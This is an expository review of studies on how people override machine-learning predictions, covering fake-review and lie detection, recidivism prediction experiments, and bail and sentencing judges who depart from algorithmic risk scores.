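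Participants rejected 26% of the model's wrong labels, but also 21% of its right ones. At that rate of catching errors, they could have rejected at most 4% of the right labels without being less accurate than the model.

Lai and Tan tested whether people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant when people saw the random heatmap and when they saw the statement of 87% accuracy, but not when they saw the real heatmap. One difference can pass a significance test and a similar one fail by chance, so these results don't show that random highlighting improves judgment. But the experiment also gives no sign that the real highlights helped people find the model's mistakes. The highlights mainly led people to accept more of the model's answers, which helped on these reviews but would have hurt on reviews where the model did poorly.

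### When the model accuses someone of lying

The calculation shows that people chose their overrides badly, but it doesn't explain why they overrode the model so often. One possible reason, unrelated to the words or their weights, is that people dislike making accusations, and labeling a review "deceptive" is one.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 373 participants and a fictitious AI lie detector. Participants read short accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work, some of which contained lies. Each account came with a prediction on a scale from −50 (confidently deceptive) to +50 (confidently truthful), but no cues or reasons. The researchers generated the predictions so that they were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants then gave their own verdict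 on the same scale.

Loconte and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, but the people it advised scored only 0.76. The inaccurate detector scored 0.54 alone, and the people it advised scored 0.57, which was not a significant difference. Detailed information about the detector's accuracy and confidence did not enable people to outperform it in either case.

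When the accurate detector predicted deception, people moved its verdict an average of 17 points towards truth, but when it predicted truth, they moved it less than 3 points towards deception. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to an accurate detector when it was more confident, but people moved further away. They shifted its least confident predictions of deception by an average of 8 points and its most confident ones by an average of 26.

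Some of that increase would appear even if people ignored confidence, because anyone who prefers moderate answers ends up furthest from the most extreme predictions. But this preference cannot explain why people moved the accurate detector's most confident accusations by 26 points and its most confident predictions of truth by only 15.

People could also shift a prediction without overriding it. The accurate detector's most confident accusations started between −40 and −50, and the median shift was 20 points, so at least half of the answers still indicated deception, but less strongly. Loconte and colleagues conclude from the fall in AUC that people also reversed many verdicts, but the AUC depends on how people ranked the accounts and does not measure how many verdicts they reversed.

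*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer count. Each of its 2,040 participants read one statement about someone's weekend plans and decided whether it was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, and they earned a bonus themselves for a correct answer. Of those who judged without help, only 19% accused the writer of lying. Another group automatically received a prediction from a real classifier that was right 67% of the time. This group accepted 87% of the classifier's predictions of truth but only 40% of its predictions of a lie, and judged 56% of the statements correctly.

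Kleinberg and Verschuere had found the same kind of loss in *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), where people who could overrule a lie-detection model brought its accuracy down to chance. They suggest truth bias as the reason.

### Disbelief or reluctance

Reluctance to accuse is strong enough to explain all the overrides in the heatmap group. Lai and Tan's model must have labeled about half the reviews deceptive, because half of them were and it was usually right. If all the overrides had been on "deceptive" labels, people would have rejected about 43% of the accusations. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, participants who received a prediction without requesting it rejected 60% of accusations. Participants in that experiment and the one by Loconte and colleagues saw no cues, so they could not have been reacting to a strange one.

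But people judging hotel reviews were probably less reluctant to accuse. Calling an anonymous review fake on Mechanical Turk does not harm its author, whereas accusations had real consequences in the study by von Schenk and colleagues.

Reluctance also seems to depend on how much people trust the advice. In another version of the weekend experiment, participants could pay five pence for the prediction, and about a third did. When the algorithm predicted a lie, 85% of them made the accusation. They do not seem to have been much keener to accuse people in general. When von Schenk and colleagues withheld the prediction from people who had asked for it, 28% of them made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who had not asked, a difference that was not statistically significant. The accusation harmed the writer just as much in either case, so people's confidence in the algorithm probably differed.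 Asking for advice may also have made them feel less responsible for acting on it.

Loconte and colleagues also consider overconfidence as an explanation. Participants who thought they were better than the detector tended to move further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). But they gave these opinions after the task, so disagreeing with the detector may have led them to think they were better. Overconfidence explains the hotel review results less well. When Lai and Tan asked participants to estimate their own scores, about 40% guessed too low and only 18% too high.

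The evidence that people rejected the model because they disbelieved its cues is weaker than one might expect, given how often this task is used to illustrate the problem. If highlighting "Chicago" or "my" had put people off, they should have overridden the model more often when they saw the heatmap than when they saw the label alone, but they did so less often. Disbelief could still have had a less direct effect, since people form their own impression of a review as they read it. Ott and colleagues mention a study of dating profiles in which people relied on textual cues that had nothing to do with deception. Someone whose own impression disagrees with the label has to decide which to trust, and highlighting the word "on" gives them no reason to give up their impression.

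This would mean that people could not interpret the patterns in the hotel reviews, rather than that they understood and rejected them. The published averages do not separate overrides of "deceptive" labels from overrides of "genuine" ones, so they cannot show how much reluctance added to the overrides. Overrides caused by reluctance would fall mostly on "deceptive" labels, while those caused by a conflict with people's own impressions could fall on both.

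## Recidivism: patterns that contradict what people believe

Predictions about defendants rest on cues that anyone can understand, such as age, earlier arrests and the current charge. Most people have ideas about what these cues imply, whereas people who read the hotel reviews could not tell what "on" or "Chicago" was supposed to mean. If people override models because they disbelieve sound patterns, the effect should be easiest to see in predictions about defendants. Liu and colleagues' 2021 experiment used two sets of court records and a task with more familiar patterns, so its results also give some idea of how much the strangeness of a pattern matters.

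### Two sets of defendants and a set of biographies

The first set of records, ICPSR, is named after the archive that distributes it. The US Department of Justice collected the records, which cover people arrested between 1990 and 2009. A missed hearing or a rearrest before trial counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues kept 40,551 adults whom courts had released, because nobody can know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The seven cues were gender, age, race, type of charge, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court.

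The second dataset, COMPAS, shares its name with a commercial risk assessment tool that US courts use. It covers 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether each one reoffended within two years. Liu and colleagues trained their own model rather than testing the commercial tool. Their model used seven cues: sex, age, race, prior crimes, the degree of the charge and two counts of juvenile offences.

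The third task, BIOS, is to identify someone's profession from a short online biography. Liu and colleagues used 205,360 biographies of psychologists, physicians, surgeons, teachers and professors, five professions that a model easily confuses. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, compared with 50% in the other two tasks.

All three models were linear support vector machines, the type Lai and Tan had used for hotel reviews. Liu and colleagues chose this type partly because it is easier to explain than more complex models.

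Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part, and test both people and the model on the other. The test cases then resemble the training cases, which gives the model an advantage. Liu and colleagues suspected that this practice made teams look worse than they would in real use, where new cases can differ from old ones. They therefore trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model on defendants aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as out-of-distribution cases.

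They picked these splits because they produced a large drop in the model's accuracy. They also drew the test sample with five different random seeds, the numbers that start a random selection, and kept the sample with the largest drop. This was a reasonable way to create a contrast, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much accuracy such models would lose in practice.

### Static and interactive explanations

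The main experiment had 1,296 participants per task, all recruited on Mechanical Turk, with 216 in each of six conditions. Each participant first went through a short training phase and then judged 10 in-distribution and 10 out-of-distribution cases. The conditions differed in the help that participants received in each phase:

| Help during training | Help while judging the 20 cases |
|---|---|
| None | None |
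| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Static help consisted of the predicted label and coloured cues, all seven for a defendant and the ten most important words for a biography.

Interactive help also let participants change a defendant's age, charge or record, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. It showed them the numerical weight of each cue as well.

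Everyone who got help in training studied five or six examples chosen to cover the model's important cues. They made a prediction, learned the true answer, and then took a short quiz, picking out one cue that counted for the prediction and one that counted against it. The quiz made sure that people knew which way the cues pointed, which readers of the highlighted hotel reviews often did not.

### Are the disbelieved patterns real?

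The 15 pilot participants, all students at the University of Colorado Boulder, worked through ICPSR and BIOS on video calls. Two of them doubted that violent charges are associated with compliance and drug charges with violation. Both seem to have assumed that a more serious charge means a greater risk.

Cohen and Reaves (2007), in *Pretrial Release of Felony Defendants in State Courts*, analysed earlier years of the same series of court records, from 1990 to 2004. Their figures mostly support the model:

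| Most serious charge | Released before trial | Missed court | Rearrested | Any misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 19% | 9% | 12% | 19% |
| Rape | 53% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Assault | 64% | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| Robbery | 44% | 21% | 21% | 35% |
| Drug trafficking | 63% | 27% | 21% | 39% |
| Other drug charges | 68% | 29% | 18% | 37% |
| All felony defendants | 62% | 23% | 17% | 33% |

The exception is robbery, a violent charge with slightly more misconduct than average. When Cohen and Reaves adjusted for age, criminal record and other factors, the predicted rate was 26% for assault, 32% for robbery, 38% for drug trafficking and 42% for other drug charges. The pattern also appears in more recent cases. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, a summary by a US pretrial research project, describes a study of New York cases from 2022, which found that people charged with violent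 felonies missed court least often, while those charged with misdemeanor drug possession had one of the highest rates of missing court.

Much of the difference between violent and drug charges comes from missed hearings. Someone who takes "violate" to mean committing a new crime will naturally look for signs of dangerousness, but those signs don't predict well whether a person will turn up in court. The students may have been partly predicting a different outcome from the one the model had learned to predict.

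Selective release may also explain the pattern, besides the self-restraint that Liu and colleagues suggest. Courts released only 19% of murder defendants and 44% of robbery defendants, and they presumably detained many of those who seemed most likely to cause trouble. The student might therefore have been right about people charged with violence in general but wrong about the released defendants in the experiment. The screen showed neither explanation, only a colour for the direction of the cue.

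Students also raised doubts that were unrelated to whether they believed a particular pattern. Several thought the ICPSR profiles left out crucial information, and one doubted that a model could be good at "predicting something that hasn't happened". A person with that doubt might override the model regardless of which cues it used. Liu and colleagues report the interview remarks as themes, without counts, so the interviews show that people sometimes reject a sound pattern because they disbelieve it, but not how often.

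### Older defendants and longer biographies

The main experiment gives these accuracies for people without any help and for the model on the same cases:

| Task | Cases | Person alone | Model alone | Person minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | In-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | In-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
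| COMPAS | Out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS | In-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| BIOS | Out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

Liu and colleagues balanced the test cases so that half of the defendants had violated or reoffended. The proportion is lower in court. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found violations among 29.8% of released defendants in the same Justice Department data. A model that always predicted no violation would therefore be right about 70% of the time in practice, so the accuracies in the table are useful only for comparing people and models on these test cases.

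On in-distribution cases, participants did significantly worse than the model in every condition of every task, which fits the usual finding that human-AI teams do worse than the model alone. Studies also usually find that a model's help makes people more accurate. This was true for BIOS but not for the two recidivism tasks, ICPSR and COMPAS, where accuracy did not differ significantly between any two conditions. In those tasks, people who saw the predicted label and an explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw neither.

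The agreement figures help explain why. With older defendants, participants agreed with the model no more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and if anything tended to agree slightly more often when it was wrong. Their disagreements were therefore no better than random. Because the model is right 68.4% of the time, overriding it at random is a mistake about two times in three.

A rough calculation also shows how far people agreed with the ICPSR model before they ever saw it. Suppose that people without help gave the model's answer at the same rate s whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy would then be:

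0.684s + 0.316(1 − s) = 0.609

This gives an s of about 0.80. If people's errors had been unrelated to the model's, the two would have agreed in only 54% of cases. Both were wrong about roughly 25% of the defendants, twice the 12% expected from independent errors. The same calculation for COMPAS gives 82% agreement.

People and the ICPSR model probably agreed so much because they relied on similar cues. The three cues most strongly correlated with the outcome were earlier failures to appear, arrests and convictions. Participants largely named the same three as the cues that had influenced them most. None of these is counterintuitive. According to Cohen and Reaves, 49% of released defendants who had previously failed to appear committed some form of misconduct, compared with 23% of those with no prior arrests. That difference is larger than the one between assault and drug trafficking.

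Disbelieving a pattern can lower accuracy only when it changes someone's answer. On this estimate, even without help, people would have disagreed with the ICPSR model on only one in five older defendants, and some of those disagreements would have come from carelessness or weighing familiar cues differently. Live help also had little room to improve accuracy. Raising agreement by ten percentage points would have added less than four points of accuracy, so a smaller rise could easily have gone unnoticed.

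One result does suggest that people's choices were worse than random. ICPSR participants who had interactive help in both phases agreed significantly more often with the model's wrong predictions than with its right ones. Mistaken beliefs about charges could explain this, because they would lead people to reject correct predictions in particular. But so could a shared reliance on criminal records. If the person and the model both treat a long record as a sign that a defendant won't comply, they will agree on a wrong prediction when such a defendant does comply. The difference was only just significant, and it appeared in one condition.

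### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu and colleagues expected people to catch more of the model's mistakes on cases unlike its training data. They write in their introduction that teams can "occasionally outperform" the model on out-of-distribution defendants, but their results are weaker than that suggests. Participants scored slightly higher than the model in some recidivism conditions, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In BIOS, participants did significantly worse than the model in every condition.

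Liu and colleagues compared all six groups with the model, including one that had no help, so some of the positive results did not come from teams in the ordinary sense. In ICPSR, four groups did better than the model on younger defendants. One of them had no help, and the one with the largest gain had interactive training but saw no predictions while judging. In COMPAS, the only group that did better than the model also judged without live predictions. Across both datasets, six groups saw the model's predictions while judging, and only two of them did better than the model.

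The accuracy gap between participants and the model was significantly smaller for out-of-distribution cases in nearly every condition. Much of the narrowing came from the model's decline. From older to younger ICPSR defendants, the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points to 55%, only a little better than chance, while the accuracy of people without help fell by 5 points.

People also got worse, unsurprisingly. Younger defendants have had less time to build up a criminal record, so the most useful cues probably distinguish less well between them. The model had the further disadvantage that it had not been trained on defendants their age. People know something about the young, but their accuracy still did not exceed 56%.

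In ICPSR, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions significantly less often for younger defendants than for older ones, in every condition. They also agreed less often with its right predictions in every condition except the one without help, which offset part of the benefit. The lower agreement with wrong predictions is some sign that people noticed when the model was unreliable, but they need not have examined its reasoning. Agreement was also lower when they had no help and could not see the predictions, because their own judgments matched the model's errors less often.

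For a model that is right 55% of the time, the break-even ratio is only 1.2, yet people still failed to beat the model. This suggests that a small gap in accuracy is not enough for people to beat the model when they have little idea which predictions are wrong.

### Why interaction did not help

Interactive explanations should help someone who struggles to weigh cues together. A participant could change a violent charge to a drug charge and see whether the charge determined the prediction or the criminal record outweighed it. In both recidivism tasks, participants who had interactive help throughout were significantly more likely to call the live assistance useful than those with static help. The median time was 12 minutes in the interactive conditions and 7 in the others.

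But they were no more accurate, and they accepted wrong predictions just as often. Some students in the pilot had barely used the controls, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues added a video and reminders before the main experiment, so lack of instruction is probably not the whole explanation.

A more basic limitation is that the controls only show what the model would predict for a different defendant. Someone who doubts that violent charges are associated with compliance can change the charge and see the prediction flip, but this is only evidence that the model uses the pattern, not that the pattern is true. A table showing how released defendants with each charge had behaved would have addressed the doubt more directly.

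Interactive explanations also seem to have changed which cues people noticed. In ICPSR, participants who had used them were more likely to name age and type of charge among their three most important cues, and less likely to name earlier convictions. In COMPAS, they named race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations reinforce existing biases. The COMPAS result is harder to interpret than the ICPSR one because race correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so participants may have learned a pattern from the model that they should not use. Participants gave all these answers in a survey at the end, and their accounts of what influenced them may be inaccurate.

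Explanations in prose have not solved the problem either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model in income and recidivism prediction. Participants who received these analyses were not significantly more accurate than those who had the model's help without them, and they did not rely on the model more appropriately, whether the analyses came one at a time or all together.

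### A task with familiar patterns

Teams can fall short of the model even when its patterns are intuitive. In the pilot, students working on BIOS looked for words such as "surgery" and "phd", understood why the model used them and felt more confident than they did when predicting recidivism. Yet the BIOS teams fell further short of the model than the recidivism teams did, which suggests that counterintuitive patterns are not the main reason for the shortfall.

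BIOS does suggest that familiarity helps people choose which predictions to reject. Participants accepted the model's right answers about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, and for short biographies the difference sometimes reached 30 to 40 points. There was no such difference with older defendants. But the BIOS model was much stronger. If the task had only two possible answers, the model's 84.1% accuracy would set a break-even ratio of 5.3, and with a 20-point difference people would have to reject fewer than 5% of its right answers to match its accuracy. Since BIOS has five possible answers, they would also have to replace each wrong one with the correct profession.

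Participants rejected the model's correct predictions more often for long biographies than for short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer text made people more confident in their own answers and so more willing to overrule the model. People who know a subject well may also override a model because the cues are familiar and they think they can interpret them better.

BIOS had more familiar patterns than the defendant task, but it also had a much larger gap between person and model, so comparing the two tasks cannot isolate the effect of familiarity. Some of the patterns in BIOS were also not obvious. In one training example, the word "she" counted towards "teacher". A reader can easily guess where that association comes from but might reasonably refuse to use it.

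The law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used make a better comparison, because the gap between human and AI accuracy was about the same as for older defendants. Liu and colleagues put people's accuracy without AI help at about 58% on those questions, seven points below the AI's. Teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on the law school questions but less accurate than the model on the defendants, so the size of the gap cannot explain why the results differed. A flaw in an argument may be easier to find than a wrong prediction about a defendant. The law school participants also had feedback throughout, while those judging defendants had it only in training.

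So counterintuitive patterns explain less than the original argument claimed. They probably caused some of the mistaken overrides in ICPSR, as the two students' comments suggest. The larger obstacle seems to be that people cannot tell which predictions about the future are wrong, even when those predictions rest on cues they accept.

### How well people predict without a model

Liu and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk workers rather than judges, and they acknowledge that teams of judges and models might perform differently. But the accuracy of unaided lay people is well established, because researchers have debated it since 2018.

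Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, started the argument by comparing the COMPAS tool with people who had little or no criminal justice expertise. They recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each one 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that participants saw seven cues per defendant, compared with the 137 available to the tool. The pooled answers about each defendant were right 67% of the time, statistically the same as the tool's 65.2%. A simple linear model with only two cues nearly matched the tool.

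Pooling the answers hid large differences between people. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the answers and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, with an average of 62%. He also treated the share of people predicting a new offence as the crowd's probability for that defendant. The crowd was overconfident, with too many probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the probabilities from statistical models were more reliable. This matters in court, where an official may want to know how likely a new offence is, not only whether it is more likely than not.

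In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy. Dressel and Farid's participants learned after each answer whether it was right, saw only a few useful cues and judged a group in which nearly half reoffended. Lin and colleagues varied these conditions in four experiments with 645 participants.

With the original cases and feedback, the result was almost the same as the original. In their last ten answers, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS tool and 68% for a new statistical model. People without feedback were right 62% of the time, close to the 60% to 61% that Liu and colleagues found for older defendants.

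The results changed when Lin and colleagues asked about violent reoffending, which only 11% of the same defendants had committed. The tool and the new model were right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83% and people without feedback only 60%. The people without feedback kept predicting too many offences, even though the instructions repeated the 11% figure. But predicting that nobody would reoffend violently would also be right 89% of the time. The models' high accuracy here reflects accounting for the base rate and does not show that they could identify the few who would offend.

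Lin and colleagues compared how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. With a few cues, people without feedback did about as well as a statistical model that used the same cues. The models did better than people when both had ten more pieces of information, on matters such as employment, education and substance use. In one group of people on probation, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that the new model ranked as riskiest contained 80%.

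People gained almost nothing from the additional information. They seem to have had trouble combining so many cues, as one of the students did with only seven. Disbelief is an unlikely explanation, because most people would expect a drinking problem or unemployment to raise the risk.

Showing people a model's answer, which already combines the cues, does not fully solve this. In Green and Chen's experiment, 554 people estimated the risk of defendants from the Justice Department data, and some of them saw a score from a model that used five cues. Those who saw the score were still less accurate than it was. They saw no weights or colours, so seeing a strange pattern cannot have caused the shortfall. Across the experiment, participants who were more confident in their performance did worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it was.

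In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021), lay participants often predicted a rearrest even when they put its likelihood well below 50%, and they spent less than ten seconds on most cases. Some apparent disagreements with a model in such experiments could therefore come from haste or a lower threshold for saying "yes", rather than from a different view of the defendant.

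### Whether judges would do better

Judges have experience that these participants lacked, but they work in worse conditions for learning because they may never find out what happened to the people they released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, argues that experiments with lay people overstate how well humans predict, because participants receive a short list of relevant facts. A judge must also consider police reports, victim statements and the defendant's manner in court, which contain a mix of useful and misleading information.

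Comparing judges with models is harder because judges do more than predict. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* notes that their decisions, unlike those of lay participants, depend partly on things unrelated to the likelihood of rearrest. Sentencing, for instance, also involves punishment and deterrence.

Bail is closer to pure prediction where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined judges who worked under such a rule. The judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge was serious. The students in the pilot had no legal training, but they made the same mistake of treating the seriousness of a charge as a measure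 of risk.

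## Judges who depart from risk scores

Young people reoffend more often than older ones, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old despite a high risk score may know this pattern and choose not to act on it. That would be different from the error of the student who thought a violent charge must make a defendant riskier.

Judges can override a model for three reasons. They may disbelieve the prediction, for instance because they doubt that age has much to do with reoffending. They may have information the model lacks, such as a report that the defendant threatened a witness. Or they may have an aim the model wasn't built for, such as fairness or giving people the punishment they deserve. Only disbelief is a failure to use a pattern. Court records show that a judge departed from a recommendation but rarely why, so researchers have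 to infer the reason.

### How a risk score reaches the judge

Most risk scores are weighted checklists. An official adds up points for things like age and earlier convictions, and a cutoff turns the total into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies the checklist that Virginia introduced in July 2002 for sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine. Virginia set a cutoff to pick out the lowest-risk quarter, and if the score fell below it, an official ticked a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could find the score further back in the worksheets, but not the probability of reoffending.

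In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for new arrest triggered a recommendation to detain. The report also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a full description of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally made their decision from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

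Liu and colleagues' profiles used colours to show which way each cue pushed the prediction, but neither format did this. A judge could therefore reject a recommendation without noticing the pattern behind it.

### The selective-labels problem

A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing or get arrested on the street, so court records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

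Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if judges also act on information that is not in the data, we cannot solve this problem by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded cues. For example, a defendant who threatened a witness may look identical in the data to one who did not.

The data alone can't establish how many judges did worse than the algorithm, because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing. Angelova and colleagues considered the extremes, in which all or none of these defendants would have misbehaved if released, and found that the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

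To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share that the judge released, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if judges released everyone. Repeating this for defendants below each score cutoff shows how the algorithm would have done at different release rates. The method assumes the line continues in the same direction, but many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so they did not have to extend it far.

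### Bail judges who did better and worse than the algorithm

The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues measured the effect of each judge's discretion as:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both misconduct rates count only released defendants, and misconduct means missing court or being rearrested. Comparing the rates at the same release rate separates a judge's leniency from the accuracy of their predictions. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, has a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did.

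About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the algorithm. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same 90/10 split.

A rough calculation shows how judges could do worse than chance. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved, but an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. That result is uncertain, because raising the 14.7% estimate by its standard error of one point would increase the 9% to about 15%. Even so, the judges do not seem to have detained an especially risky group.

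Judges who disbelieved the algorithm's patterns should have consistently weighted some recorded cues differently than it did, and a model trained on their decisions could learn those weights. Angelova and colleagues built such models separately for judges who probably did worse than the algorithm and for the rest. The misconduct rate under the weaker judges was 3.5 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. Their consistent use of the algorithm's cues explained only 0.7 of those points, or 1.0 when the models also included other facts from the report. These estimates are imprecise, and the models would miss disbelief that varied from case to case. But consistent disagreement about what the cues mean seems to explain a fairly small part of the gap, while most of it came from decisions the models could not predict.

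Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study, in which a model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model reproduces the judges' consistent beliefs, including mistaken ones, but removes much of their inconsistency, so the inconsistency must have made their decisions worse.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones and used its cues similarly. Both groups released people facing drug charges about two percentage points more often than other defendants with the same score, perhaps because they considered such charges minor, as one of the students in the pilot did.

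The groups differed more in how they handled information the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whom pretrial officers had flagged as a concern and people accused of violence against an adult, and both facts did predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues do not give figures for these predictions. A judge who had learned from the Justice Department records that violent charges are associated with compliance could have made mistakes by applying that lesson here.

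Weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, but the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Private information can therefore make an override better or worse, depending on whether the judge can tell what is relevant. Years of experience did not predict which judges would do well, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

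### A randomized trial in Dane County

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues dealt with selective labels by randomizing whether a judge saw the risk scores. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used US risk tool, calculates three risk scores from age and criminal history. A separate formula combines these scores with local priorities to recommend one of the two options.

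Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Randomization makes this number about the same whether or not the judge sees the score. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these 75 people without the score and to 58 with it, then needless cash bail must have risen from 15 people to 17. Researchers never observe the 75, but the drop of two in signature bonds for these people implies a rise of two in needless cash bail. They can therefore measure how the score changes the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

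Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy in predicting missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did. Because the tool changed so few decisions, it could not have changed accuracy much.

The published counts also show that most of the judge's disagreement with the tool was not a response to seeing its recommendations. When the judge saw them, the judge rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, close to the override rates in the mid-Atlantic city. When the judge did not see them, the judge's decisions still differed from 57% and 15% of them, respectively.

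An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found tentative signs that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. If that difference is real, the judge used the same information differently for women and men, but the decisions alone don't show whether this was because of beliefs about women's risk or a wish to spare them.

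Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations alone. They could only put bounds on the difference, because when the tool recommends a signature bond and the judge requires cash, no one can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. The bounds were still narrow enough to show that following the tool would have led to more needless cash bail. The evidence did not favor the tool alone at any of the relative weights they tried for needless cash bail and missed risks.

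This result doesn't necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that most bail judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies compare different things. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Only 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so by that measure alone, most recommendations for cash bail would be mistakes even if the scores ranked defendants well. The tool may therefore have done worse than the judge because officials set its cutoff too strictly. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant.

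### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia judges may weigh punishment and mercy as well as risk when sentencing. They followed the risk tool's recommendation to avoid jail or prison in only 44% of the cases that received it. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same risk score and sentence under the state's guidelines, whether or not the tool had recommended leniency.

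In a 2023 appendix, Stevenson and Doleac found that young defendants also received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The difference hardly changed when they controlled for a second risk estimate that used more of each defendant's record. Judges' leniency toward young defendants therefore did not come from records showing that these defendants were safer than their scores suggested.

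The tool still made judges somewhat harsher towards the young. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the tool with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Young people's chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older people's, compared with 15 in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. Judges seem to have let the score influence them, but they treated young defendants much more leniently than it implied.

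Stevenson and Doleac counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone, so people who spent that time in prison mostly counted as not reoffending. Because they did not try to estimate what each imprisoned defendant would have done if free, their measure can't be used to score a judge's predictions. It can still show whether the policy reduced crime, and they found no robust evidence that it did.

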